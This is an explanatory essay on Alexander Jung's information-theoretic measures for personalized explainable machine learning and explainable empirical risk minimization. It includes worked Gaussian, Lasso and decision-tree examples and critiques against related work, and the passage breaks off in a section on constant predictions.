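# Alexander Jung's explainable empirical risk minimization and personalized explanations

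## The problem of explaining a prediction to a particular person

Alexander Jung, a professor of machine learning at Aalto University in Finland, has proposed with co-authors that a prediction is explainable to a particular person to the extent that the person can anticipate it. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (Jung and Nardelli, 2020) uses this idea to choose which explanation to show a given user. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, including Jung, 2020) builds it into training, so that the model's predictions are easier for the user to foresee. Both proposals combine supervised learning, in which a computer fits a rule to examples, with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

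### Learning a rule from examples

Suppose the task is to predict a day's maximum temperature from its minimum. Each day is a data point, its minimum is the feature x, and its maximum is the label y. Jung's textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes features from labels largely by how hard they are to obtain. Features are easy to measure or compute, while labels are the facts of real interest and often require expert work, such as that of a team of marine biologists in the Baltic Sea. A hypothesis h is a function that turns x into a prediction ŷ = h(x). The hypothesis space H is the set of functions a learning method can choose from.

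A loss function scores each prediction. For temperatures the usual choice is the squared error, (ŷ − y)², so a forecast two degrees off costs 4 and a forecast three degrees off costs 9. Ideally one would pick the hypothesis with the smallest risk, meaning the smallest expected loss on a new day. But nobody can compute the risk, because that would take the full probability distribution of the weather. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) uses the average loss on a training set of m past days instead, and picks

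$$\hat h \in \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal H} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big((x^{(i)},y^{(i)}),h\big).$$

The average is the empirical risk. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as a proxy for the risk and uses the term "generalization gap" for the difference between them. Here is an invented training set of three days, in degrees Celsius, with the predictions of three candidate hypotheses:

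| Minimum x | Maximum y | 1.125x + 6.25 | x + 7 | 0.09375x² + 8.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 10 | 18 | 17.5 | 17 | 18 |
| Empirical risk | | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |

Among all straight lines, 1.125x + 6.25 has the smallest empirical risk, so ERM over lines returns it. If the hypothesis space also includes parabolas, ERM returns the curve in the last column, which passes through all three points. But for a day with a minimum of −10, this curve predicts a maximum of 18, the same as for a minimum of +10, which is absurd. The line predicts −5 for the colder day. The curve overfits, which is a risk whenever the hypothesis space is large compared with the training set.

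The usual remedy is a regularizer, a penalty R(h) that training adds to the empirical risk with some weight λ ≥ 0:

$$h^{(\lambda)} \in \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal H} \hat L(h) + \lambda R(h).$$

For straight lines, ridge regression sets R(h) to the square of the slope. With λ = 4/3, the chosen line is x + 7, which fits the three days slightly worse and responds slightly less to the feature than the line chosen without a penalty. A constraint, R(h) ≤ η, can replace the penalty. In the example, η = 1 also gives x + 7, and in general a suitable η reproduces the solution for a given λ. Regularizers normally serve to lower the risk, but Zhang and colleagues use one to penalize the user's uncertainty about the predictions.

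### Uncertainty in bits

Such a penalty needs a number for uncertainty, and information theory supplies one in entropy. For a prediction with finitely many possible values,

$$H(\hat y) = -\sum_{\hat y} p(\hat y)\,\log_2 p(\hat y),$$

in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Imagine a model with four possible forecasts (cold, cool, mild and warm), each of which it issues on a quarter of all days. Someone who knows nothing else about the day faces 2 bits of uncertainty.

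Now suppose that from October to March the model predicts "cold" under a clear sky and "cool" under cloud, and from April to September it predicts "warm" under a clear sky and "mild" under cloud. Clear and cloudy days are equally common in both halves of the year. A user who knows which half of the year it is but hasn't looked outside is left with two equally likely forecasts, or 1 bit of uncertainty. This remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(ŷ|u), where u is the user signal, a number or category attached to a data point that represents how this user sees it (the letter calls it the "user summary"). Here u is the half of the year. Conditional entropy is an average over the values of u, so a user with a moderate conditional entropy may be quite sure of the forecast on some days and very unsure on others.

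Let an explanation e now accompany the forecast. The conditional mutual information is the average amount by which e reduces the uncertainty of someone who already knows u:

$$I(e;\hat y\,|\,u) = H(\hat y\,|\,u) - H(\hat y\,|\,u,e).$$

If e reports the sky, it leaves no uncertainty and so gives the user 1 bit of information. If e reports the season, it gives this user no information, though it would give 1 bit to someone who had no idea of the date. A report on the sky that is wrong one time in four leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so it gives the user only 0.19 bits of information.

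These quantities all involve the prediction ŷ but not the label y, so the conditional entropy is also low for a user who reliably foresees a bad model's mistakes.

Temperatures in degrees are continuous, and for them the sum becomes an integral and entropy becomes differential entropy, which is less well behaved. A prediction spread evenly over an interval of a degrees has differential entropy log₂ a: that is 1 bit for two degrees, 0 for one degree and −1 for half a degree. So negative values are ordinary, and zero doesn't mean certainty. Units matter as well, since restating the same predictions in Fahrenheit adds about 0.85 bits. Conditional mutual information has neither oddity. It is a difference between two entropies, so the change of units cancels, and it never falls below zero. (The EERM measure of explainability, a constant minus the conditional entropy, gets no such protection.)

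Jung's worked examples for continuous predictions assume Gaussian distributions. A Gaussian's differential entropy is negative when its standard deviation is below about 0.24. In *The Aalto Dictionary of Machine Learning*, Jung, Olioumtsevits and colleagues (2026) note that the Gaussian has the largest differential entropy of all distributions with a given covariance. A Gaussian formula with the right variance may therefore overestimate uncertainty but won't underestimate it.

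### Two routes to explainable machine learning

Most work on explainable machine learning takes one of two routes. The first is to use only models simple enough to read. In a linear model with few features, a reader can inspect the weights, and if the features have comparable scales, a large weight marks an influential feature. In a shallow decision tree, a reader can follow the few yes/no tests to the output. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, model this route as ERM restricted to the interpretable hypotheses in H. Because these are a subset of H, the restriction can't lower the smallest achievable empirical risk, but it can lower the risk on new data, as the example of the line and the parabola suggests.

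Applying the constraint requires first deciding which hypotheses count as interpretable, and Zhang and colleagues find no widely accepted definition. The category is loose enough that *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Explainable Machine Learning* (Jung, 2020), a preprint of the letter, lists artificial neural networks as intrinsically interpretable alongside linear models and decision trees, although neural networks are more often cited as black boxes. Jung's reason is that a network's internal activations can serve as elementary properties of a data point.

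The second route leaves the model as it is and explains its predictions afterwards, or post hoc. Many post hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's outputs on chosen inputs. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, probes the model near one data point and fits a simple surrogate there, such as a linear model with few features. The surrogate may misrepresent the model, so evaluators check its fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the model's input-output behavior. Even if the surrogate is faithful, the user still has to be able to understand the list of weights or small tree offered as the explanation.

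Jung starts from this difficulty. A statistician can understand "1.125x + 6.25" at a glance. Jung argues that for a user with no training in linear algebra, linear regression with few features may be as much of a black box as any other model. That user would probably be better served by "expect about seven degrees more than the day's low". Even trained readers struggle to grasp a linear hypothesis over a huge number of features. Neither the preprint of the letter nor the EERM preprint cites a user study for the contrast between the statistician and the untrained user, so it rests on a fairly safe appeal to experience. If the contrast holds, interpretability depends on the reader as well as on the hypothesis h, and no single list of interpretable hypotheses can suit everyone.

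### Earlier calls for personalized explanation

Others had reached this conclusion before Jung. Schneider and Handali's *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning* (2019), a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems, lists four things a system might need to know about the "explainee", the person who receives the explanation: their prior knowledge (of machine learning and of the subject), the information they would use to make the decision, their preferences, and the purpose of the explanation. The system could then adjust the explanation's complexity, the features or examples it puts first, and its presentation. To explain a diagnosis to a pediatrician, for instance, it might choose past cases of children over those of adults.

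Schneider and Handali also sorted 21 existing works by how much they personalized. Those that tailored explanations to individuals were either recommender systems, which already hold personal data, or interfaces in which users adjusted the settings by hand. None of the 21 offered a general method for collecting information from a person to adapt explanations automatically.

Schneider and Handali went further and described "intrinsic personalization", which means training a model both to solve the task and to explain its decisions to a particular person. EERM took much the same approach a year later. They cited earlier methods that could be personalized. Ross and colleagues had trained a neural network to agree with experts' reasons for classifying an image, and Wu and colleagues had regularized a network by the depth of the decision tree needed to approximate it. Schneider and Handali did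 not write down an objective function with a term for the user. They thought mathematical measures of explanation quality were underexplored, and cited a review in which only 5% of papers dealt with evaluating explainability methods.

Several research groups have tested explanations by asking people to work out what the model would output, and recording their accuracy and response time. The degree to which people can do this correctly is called simulatability. Jung aims to measure the same ability, but computes it from user signals and predictions, without asking the user to guess anything.

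Schneider and Handali also warned that tailoring an explanation to a person can make it less faithful to the model. If a model recognizes a bird mainly by its body but the user looks at heads, an explanation that highlights the head will suit the user but misdescribe the model. A method that personalizes explanations therefore needs some way to keep them true to the model.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, let the user tailor the explanation. Their system explains the output of a decision tree through a conversation in natural language, based on counterfactual statements of the form "had this feature been different, the prediction would have been different too". The user can restrict which features may appear in these statements or ask "What if?" follow-up questions. Sokol and Flach count it as an advantage that the system does not need a model of the user's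 mental model beforehand, which they regard as difficult to build. Jung instead assumes that a single variable u can represent what the user already knows about a data point. Because the conversational design does not quantify this knowledge, it offers no way to compute which of two explanations would be more informative to that user.

Jung's contribution is the formula more than the call for personalization, and part of the formula also had a precedent. Chen and colleagues used the mutual information between an explanation and a prediction in 2018, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Jung added the conditioning on u. The preprint of the letter cites neither Schneider and Handali nor Sokol and Flach. The most similar work that Jung discusses there is a recommender system by McInerney and colleagues, which can justify a recommendation by the user's past purchases but has no probabilistic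 model of the user's background.

### Publication record

The letter came first. Jung is the only author listed on its preprint, and the preprint's title lacks the word "Personalized". The published version adds Nardelli as an author, and LUT University in Finland lists it under 7 May 2020. It appears on pages 825–829 of volume 27 of *IEEE Signal Processing Letters*, according to its entry in the dblp bibliography.

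The EERM preprint followed in September 2020. One of its revisions, which cites work from 2022, lists Linli Zhang, Georgios Karakasidis, Arina Odnoblyudova, Leyla Dogruel and Jung as authors and applies the method to offensive language on social media. The journal version, *Explainable empirical risk minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2024), adds Yu Tian as a sixth author and also reports an experiment on weather prediction. It has a 2023 copyright notice and appeared in the March 2024 issue of *Neural Computing and Applications* (volume 36, issue 8, pages 3983–3996).

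## Choosing the explanation that tells a given user most

In their 2020 letter, Jung and Nardelli take a trained model as given and consider only what to show the user alongside each prediction. The prediction ŷ = h(x), the user signal u(x) and the explanation e(x) all depend on the features x of a data point. They suggest that the user signal could be the output of a simpler model that uses only the few features the user thinks relevant, or a higher-level feature such as the spacing of the eyes in a picture of a face. An explanation might be a few feature values, an average over neighbouring pixels, or a well-chosen example from the data.

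Any of the three may involve chance, but they depend on one another only through x:

$$p(u,\hat y,e,x,y)=p(u\,|\,x)\;p(e\,|\,x)\;p(\hat y\,|\,x)\;p(x,y).$$

The variables u, e and ŷ are conditionally independent given x, so I(e; ŷ|x) = 0. Someone who knew every feature and could compute h would therefore gain nothing from any explanation. Explanations have value in this model only because u is usually a much coarser description of the data point than x.

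The best explanation e* is the one that gives this user the most information about the prediction, among a set F of allowed explanations:

$$e^*\in\arg\max_{e\in\mathcal F}\; I(e;\hat y\,|\,u).$$

The formula measures how much the explanation would have helped the user guess the prediction before seeing it. The user normally sees the prediction too, which leaves no uncertainty about it.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) already contained most of this two years earlier. Its method, L2X, selects k features for each data point to maximize the mutual information I(X_S; Y) between the selected features X_S and the model's response Y. In theory, the best subset is the one that allows the shortest encoding of the response, on average. In practice, L2X maximizes a lower bound on the mutual information, using one neural network to select features and another to predict the response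 from them. When L2X picked ten words from each film review, crowd workers who saw only those words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, excluding those they found neutral. The user can choose k, but the formula includes nothing else about the user, so everyone who chooses the same k gets the same words for a given review.

Jung and Nardelli added the conditioning on u, so an explanation is not credited for what the user already knows. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) explains forecasts using a quantity of the same form, I(E; Y|C), where C is context that the reader has already received. Conditioning on C is also meant to avoid counting the same information twice.

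### The Gaussian linear case

Jung and Nardelli work out in full the case where the features are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the prediction ŷ = wᵀx and the user signal u = vᵀx are both linear in them. An explanation consists of the values of at most s features, whose indices form the set 𝓔.

1. The conditional mutual information is a difference of two entropies, H(ŷ|u) − H(ŷ|u, e). The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, and the constants cancel:

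$$I(e;\hat y\,|\,u)=\tfrac12\log\sigma^2_{\hat y|u}-\tfrac12\log\sigma^2_{\hat y|u,\mathcal E}.$$

2. The first term doesn't depend on the explanation. So the best explanation is the one that leaves the smallest conditional variance σ² of the prediction, given u and the chosen features.

3. For jointly Gaussian variables, this conditional variance equals the smallest mean squared error that any linear formula can achieve in predicting ŷ from u and the chosen features. The problem becomes a regression:

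$$\min_{\alpha,\;\|\beta\|_0\le s}\;\mathrm E\big[(\hat y-\alpha u-\beta^T x)^2\big].$$

Here ‖β‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients in β, and the features with those coefficients make up the explanation. The regression's target is the model's prediction ŷ, not the true label y.

For an invented example, take three independent features with variance 1, a model ŷ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, and s = 1. A user who knows x₁ faces a remaining variance of 2² + 1² = 5. Learning x₂ reduces it to 1, for a gain of ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A user who knows x₃ instead faces a variance of 3² + 2² = 13 and does best to learn x₁, which leaves 4. That gain is ½ ln(13/4) ≈ 0.59 nats. The table lists the gain in nats from each feature for these two users and two others:

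| Feature in the explanation | User knows nothing | User knows x₁ | User knows x₃ | User knows x₁ + x₂ + x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.51 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| x₂ | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.69 |

Without conditioning on u, the best single feature for everybody would be x₁, which is useless to the user who already knows it. In the last column, the user knows the sum u of the features, and the prediction can be written as 2u + x₁ − x₃. Given u, x₂ adds nothing despite its weight of 2, while x₃, which has the smallest weight, is as informative as x₁. The usual way to explain a linear model, by listing the largest weights, would not show this.

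### From the formula to an algorithm

As in ERM, Jung and Nardelli replace the expectation with an average over m data points. The algorithm needs the features, the prediction and the user signal for each of them, and the user has to supply the signals. It then looks for the best set of at most s features. That search quickly becomes infeasible, since 100 features already contain more than 75 million subsets of size five. The letter therefore proposes the Lasso, a standard method that replaces the limit on the number of nonzero coefficients with a penalty on their absolute size:

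$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(\hat y^{(i)}-\alpha u^{(i)}-\beta^Tx^{(i)}\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

This problem is convex, so computers can solve it efficiently even with many features. A large enough λ makes some coefficients exactly zero. In the three-feature example with plenty of data, λ = 3 correctly leaves only x₂ for the user who knows x₁. For the user who knows x₃, the same λ leaves both x₁ and x₂, and leaving only x₁ requires a λ between 4 and 6. The system would therefore have to tune λ separately for each user to keep explanations equally short.

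Jung and Nardelli say that the Lasso finds the right features if the features are only weakly correlated with each other and with u. Weak correlation with u can be realistic even though u is a combination of features. For example, the average of 100 independent features with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of them. Weak correlation between the features is harder to satisfy. The letter's test case uses pixels from an aerial photograph, and neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated.

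A small example shows how correlation can keep the Lasso from finding the best explanation. Let ŷ = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent, and add a feature x₃ that the model does not use but that has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three features have variance 1, and the user knows nothing relevant. With s = 2, the best explanation is x₁ and x₂, because together they determine the prediction. But the Lasso never selects this pair. It selects x₃ alone for λ between 1.4 and 2.4 and all three features for any smaller positive λ.

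The criterion itself also has a problem in this example, even if the search is exact. With s = 1, the best explanation is x₃, which the model doesn't use. It leaves a variance of 0.56, against 1 for either of the features that the model does use. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, discuss a similar problem with the old philosophical example of a man who takes birth control pills. To someone who doesn't know that he couldn't become pregnant anyway, the pills make it less surprising that he isn't pregnant, but they don't explain it. Harding and colleagues therefore require an answer to "why?" to name an actual cause. The letter has no such requirement, although one could impose it through F by allowing only features with nonzero weight.

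### How much depends on the allowed set

Jung and Nardelli introduce F to keep explanations comprehensible and efficient to compute. They compare it to the hypothesis space in ordinary machine learning, and say that choosing F means trading off comprehensibility, informativeness and the amount of computation.

If F contains every function of the features, it contains h itself, so e(x) = h(x) is an allowed explanation. This explanation only repeats the prediction, but no other can score higher because it leaves no uncertainty about the prediction. If the prediction has finitely many possible values, the gain is H(ŷ|u), all the uncertainty the user had about it. In the Gaussian case, the gain is infinite unless u already determines ŷ. For example, a bank customer who asks why the model gave a credit score of 640 would hear that the score is 640, and by this measure no account of the customer's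 income and debts could be a better explanation.

Comprehensibility therefore depends entirely on F, and whoever sets F must account for what the user can understand. In the Gaussian case, F allows only individual features, and at most s of them, so an explanation can't repeat the prediction unless a feature nearly duplicates it. But the letter gives no method for choosing s or for checking whether a user can understand a given feature. Its motivating example is a user with no training in linear algebra. That user may know as much about a data point as a statistician does, and so have the same u. If both also have the same F, they get the same explanation, because the formula adapts only to what users know about the data point.

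Explanations that repeat the answer also cause trouble in practice. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, scored written justifications for answers to yes/no questions by how much they helped a language model predict the answer from the question. Lists of relevant facts compiled by people scored 0.121, while a sentence that merely stated the answer scored 0.673. Jiang and colleagues then detected the words that give the answer away and trained the evaluating model to ignore them. With this change, the lists of facts scored 0.115 and the stated answer scored 0.038.

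Another remedy is to condition on a vacuous justification, one that just combines the question and the answer in a sentence, so that only further information counts. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *REV*, and on a set of commonsense questions their measure ranked human-written justifications first and vacuous ones low. The measure did badly in Jiang and colleagues' test, where the bare answer scored 0.147 and the facts −0.038. A vacuous justification may already determine the answer, leaving no uncertainty for a good one to remove. The letter's measure would have the same problem if it conditioned on the prediction, since every explanation would then score exactly zero.

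Limiting the number of features isn't always enough either. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) had L2X select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The second network identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. The selecting network had in effect classified the image itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position, so the pixel conveyed the classification without explaining it. The letter's Gaussian version avoids this problem because it uses the same features for every data point and only their values change. However, this also means it can't point to different features in different cases, which L2X was designed to do.

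### An ideal user

The measure also assumes that the user knows the joint distribution of u, e and ŷ and reasons perfectly from it. In the three-feature example, the user who knows x₁ is given a value as the explanation, such as "x₂ is 1.4". The user must already know that the model multiplies x₂ by 2 to turn this value into a better guess. Someone who has never seen the formula may learn nothing about the prediction, yet the measured gain is still 0.80 nats.

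Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the general problem with encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information, in the standard sense, as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. They replace conditional entropy with

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathrm E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

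where 𝒱 is the set of prediction rules the observer can use, and f[x](y) is the probability that the rule f assigns to the outcome y after seeing x. With all possible rules in 𝒱, this is ordinary conditional entropy. With fewer, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. Applied to the letter, this would let a statistician and an untrained user with the same u have different sets 𝒱, and so receive different explanations. That seems to me a more natural place for the difference than F, though someone would have to find out which rules each user can apply.

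 It would not solve the problem of repetition, however, since the scores in *RORA* that favoured the bare answer are already of this kind.

Assuming an ideal user causes a second difficulty when u contains a lot of information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal decision-maker who sees the features and the prediction can't decide any better with an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation can therefore help people only because they fall short of that ideal. The letter's equation I(e; ŷ|x) = 0 likewise means that an explanation can't help an ideal user who knows x guess the prediction. A doctor who has read the whole patient record may still not know how the model got from the record to a risk score, but if u is the whole record, the measure assigns zero to every explanation the doctor could receive.

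An alternative is to model how the user reasons. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) describes a method that selects examples using a model of the user's current beliefs and inductive biases, and judges those examples by how far they shift the user's inferences toward a chosen goal. The method does not assume that users know the true distribution, but it requires a model of their beliefs, which is much more than one number u per data point.

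### The claim to be first

Jung and Nardelli write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first information-theoretic approach to personalized explainable machine learning. Besides Chen and colleagues' method and Schneider and Handali's proposal, their letter had at least two other precedents. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues computed explanations of an AI system's plans from the user's own, differing model of the task. The system suggests changes to that model until the plan looks optimal to the user. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2017), Yang and Shafto proposed explaining models through small, carefully selected sets of examples, using a probabilistic account of the learner.

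None of these maximizes the mutual information between explanation and prediction given what the user knows, so the claim is plausible if read narrowly. The underlying idea is much older. In *A pragmatic approach to explanations*, Gärdenfors (1980) argued that one can judge an explanation only relative to a "knowledge situation", and that it must make the fact in question more believable to someone in that situation. He added that it must do so "in a non-trivial way", and the letter's only counterpart to this condition is the choice of F.

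## Training a model to be predictable to its user

The letter's method explains a finished model, while EERM changes the model itself. Zhang and colleagues count a hypothesis as explainable to a user if it makes similar predictions for data points with similar user signals:

$$h(x^{(1)})\approx h(x^{(2)})\quad\text{whenever}\quad u^{(1)}\approx u^{(2)}.$$

A user who judges the weather by the date, for example, should get about the same forecast for any two days in mid-July. The user signal can come from many sources, such as survey answers and biophysical measurements. In the letter, it depended only on the features, but in EERM the features, label and user signal have a joint distribution p(x, y, u), so u may contain information that the features lack, such as what the user saw out of the window.

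### From the definition to a penalty

To turn this condition into a number, Zhang and colleagues use the conditional entropy of the predictions given the user signal. They call the result subjective explainability:

$$E(h|u)=C-H(h|u),\qquad H(h|u)=-\mathrm E\big[\log p(\hat y\,|\,u)\big].$$

The constant C has no effect on training. Zhang and colleagues set it so that the hypothesis from plain ERM scores 0, so E(h|u) measures how much less uncertainty the user has than with plain ERM. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

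Conditional entropy doesn't exactly match the informal condition. If predictions are categories, entropy doesn't depend on how far apart they are. A user who expects either 10 or 11 degrees with equal probability has 1 bit of uncertainty, and so does a user who expects either −20 or 30 with equal probability. Entropy also doesn't depend on how close two user signals are. A model that predicts 5 degrees for every day in June and 25 for every day in July has zero conditional entropy given the month, though a user might find the jump baffling.

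EERM adds an estimate Ĥ of the conditional entropy to the empirical risk, either as a penalty or as a constraint:

$$h^{(\lambda)}\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\hat L(h)+\lambda\hat H(h|u),\qquad h^{(\eta)}\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\hat L(h)\ \text{ such that }\ \hat H(h|u)\le\eta.$$

Explainable ERM reduces to plain ERM when λ = 0 or η is large enough. A larger λ or a smaller η makes the predictions easier to anticipate and usually raises the empirical risk.

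EERM training returns only a hypothesis h, chosen to make H(ŷ|u) small, whereas the letter's method chooses an explanation e to make H(ŷ|u, e) small. Because EERM produces no separate explanation, it avoids the danger that a tailored explanation misdescribes the model, but a user who asks why the model made a prediction gets no answer. A developer who wants both a predictable model and explanations could add the explanations afterwards, or train a hypothesis whose output is a pair (e(x), ŷ), a form that appears in *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (Pfau and Jung, 2024).

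Zhang and colleagues place EERM between the two usual approaches to explainable machine learning. Like post hoc methods, it doesn't restrict the type of model, and like simple models, it needs no added explanation. But it requires control over training, so it can't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

### Linear regression

For a linear hypothesis h(x) = wᵀx, Zhang and colleagues reuse the letter's Gaussian model, in which the conditional entropy is half the logarithm of the conditional variance, up to a constant. With no explanation in the regression, this variance is

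$$\sigma^2_{\hat y|u}=\min_{\alpha}\;\mathrm E\big[(w^Tx-\alpha u)^2\big].$$

They replace the expectation with an average over the training set and use the variance itself, without the logarithm, as Ĥ. The algorithm solves

$$\min_{w,\alpha}\;\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\big(y^{(i)}-w^Tx^{(i)}\big)^2+\lambda\big(w^Tx^{(i)}-\alpha u^{(i)}\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the label, and the second pulls it towards the user signal, rescaled by whichever α fits best. For a fixed α, this is ordinary least squares with each label y replaced by the weighted average (y + λαu)/(1 + λ). The problem is convex, and u is used only in training, so the finished model takes only x as input.

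Zhang and colleagues justify dropping the logarithm by saying that applying any increasing function to the entropy estimate only relabels λ or η. That is right for the constrained form, but in the penalized form dropping the logarithm also affects whether the problem has a minimum. With the logarithm, shrinking all the weights towards zero would drive the objective to minus infinity, however small λ is, because the logarithm of a variance goes to minus infinity as the variance goes to zero. The variance itself can't fall below zero, so using it without the logarithm gives the problem a proper minimum.

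The earlier example with three independent features shows the effect on a model. Suppose now that the label is exactly y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ and that there is plenty of data. When u is a linear function of the features, the algorithm keeps the part of the best prediction that is a multiple of u and divides the rest by 1 + λ:

| λ | Hypothesis if the user knows x₁ | Risk | Hypothesis if the user knows x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Risk |
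|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ | 0 | 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ | 0 |
| 1 | 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 1.25 | 2.5x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.5x₃ | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.2x₃ | 3.2 | 2.2x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.8x₃ | 1.28 |
| → ∞ | 3x₁ | 5 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ | 2 |

The letter's method would give the user who knows x₁ the value of x₂, while EERM gives this user a model that depends less on x₂.

Different users can also get different predictions for the same data point. With λ = 1 and feature values of 1, 2 and 0, the label is 7, but the first user's model predicts 5 and the second user's predicts 6.5. In a hospital, two doctors could see different risk scores for the same patient. The letter's method always gives every user the same prediction for a given data point. Separate models are more natural in federated learning, where many devices or organizations each train on their own data. Jung's textbook *Federated Learning*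 (2025) adds a penalty for low subjective explainability to each local model's loss function.

### The cost of predictability with one feature

With a single feature and the hypothesis ŷ = w₁x + w₀, Zhang and colleagues can write down the trade-off exactly. They assume that x, y and u are jointly Gaussian. The variance of the prediction given u is then w₁²σ²(x|u), where σ²(x|u) is the variance of the feature that remains once u is known. The requirement that ½ log σ²(ŷ|u) be at most η becomes

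$$w_1^2\le\frac{\exp(2\eta)}{\sigma^2_{x|u}}.$$

So the constraint is a cap on the slope. Ridge regression caps the slope too, but here the cap depends on the user. If the slope that plain ERM would choose with unlimited data, σ(x,y)/σ²(x), is within the cap, the best hypothesis keeps it. Otherwise, the best slope is the largest one allowed, with the same sign. The intercept w₀ is free and adjusts to the means. The smallest achievable risk is

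$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2_{y|x} & \text{if the plain slope is within the cap,}\\[4pt] \sigma_x^2\,\dfrac{e^{2\eta}}{\sigma^2_{x|u}}-2|\sigma_{x,y}|\,\dfrac{e^{\eta}}{\sigma_{x|u}}+\sigma_y^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose all three variances are 1, the covariance of x and y is 0.8, and η = ln 0.32, so that the prediction may have a standard deviation of at most 0.32 given u. Without the constraint, the slope is 0.8 and the risk is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With it, the result depends on how well u tracks x:

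| Correlation of u with x | σ(x\|u) | Largest allowed slope | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.92 or more | 0.4 or less | 0.8 or more | 0.36 |

For the user with a correlation of 0.6, the risk is 0.4² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 1 = 0.52. The same level of predictability raises the risk less for a user who can judge the feature well, and above a correlation of about 0.92 it doesn't raise the risk at all.

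Zhang and colleagues say that requiring explainability will typically lead to a large risk if u is nearly uncorrelated with the label y, but the correlation between u and y doesn't appear in the one-feature formula. If u has a correlation of 0.6 with x in this example, the risk is 0.52 whether u's correlation with y is 0, 0.96 or anything in between. With one feature, the constraint can only flatten the line. With several, it also changes their relative weights, so the correlation between u and y affects the risk. In the three-feature example, the risk for very large λ is 5 when u is x₁, which has a correlation of 0.80 with the label, and 2 when u is the sum of the features, which has a correlation of 0.93.

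### Decision trees

For classification, Zhang and colleagues apply the constrained form to decision trees. They restrict both the label and the user signal to two values for ease of exposition. The first test in every tree is a test of u. Each later test has two outcomes and can add at most 1 bit to the entropy of the prediction. A tree of depth d has at most d − 1 tests after the first, so H(h|u) is at most d − 1 bits, and they use this bound as the estimate Ĥ. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues set out the algorithm as follows:

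1. Round η up to a whole number and use it as the maximum depth.
2. Split the training set into the data points with u = 0 and those with u = 1.
3. Grow a separate tree, no deeper than the maximum, on each part.
4. For a new data point, predict with the tree that belongs to its value of u.

Rounding up is a small mistake. With a limit of 1.5 bits, it allows two tests, for which the bound is 2 bits. That is over the limit, so rounding down would be correct.

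Because of the last step, the system needs u for every new data point, which the linear algorithm does not. A computer can easily determine u if u records whether a message contains certain keywords. But if u is a survey answer, someone has to question the user about each data point before the model can make a prediction.

The entropy limit itself is also a problem for yes/no classifiers, because a prediction with two possible values never has more than 1 bit of entropy. Every such classifier therefore satisfies the 2-bit limit that Zhang and colleagues use in their hate-speech experiment, and the limit restricts only the depth of the trees. Smaller values of η don't help much, since η = 0 makes each tree's prediction constant, while any η above 0 and up to 1 allows one test, which can leave the full bit of uncertainty. Only a limit between 0 and 1 bit would restrict yes/no predictions without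 making them constant for each u, and no setting of η enforces one. With more classes, the limit could have some effect, since two tests lead to at most four different predictions for each value of u.

A deeper tree can even leave less uncertainty about its answers than a shallower one. A single test that splits the data points evenly between yes and no leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, while a tree with ten levels of tests that answers "no" 99% of the time leaves only 0.08 bits. In the linear case, Zhang and colleagues mainly require their estimator to rise and fall with the conditional entropy, and depth fails that requirement here. It would be simple to estimate the entropy directly by counting how often the model answers "yes" for each value of u. Limiting depth does make a tree easier for people to follow, but that is the older idea of using simple models.

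### Constant predictions and the user's own view

A model that forecasts 10 degrees every day is perfectly predictable, so under the equations it has the highest possible subjective explainability for every user. The conditional entropy of its predictions is zero if they are categories and minus infinity if they are continuous.

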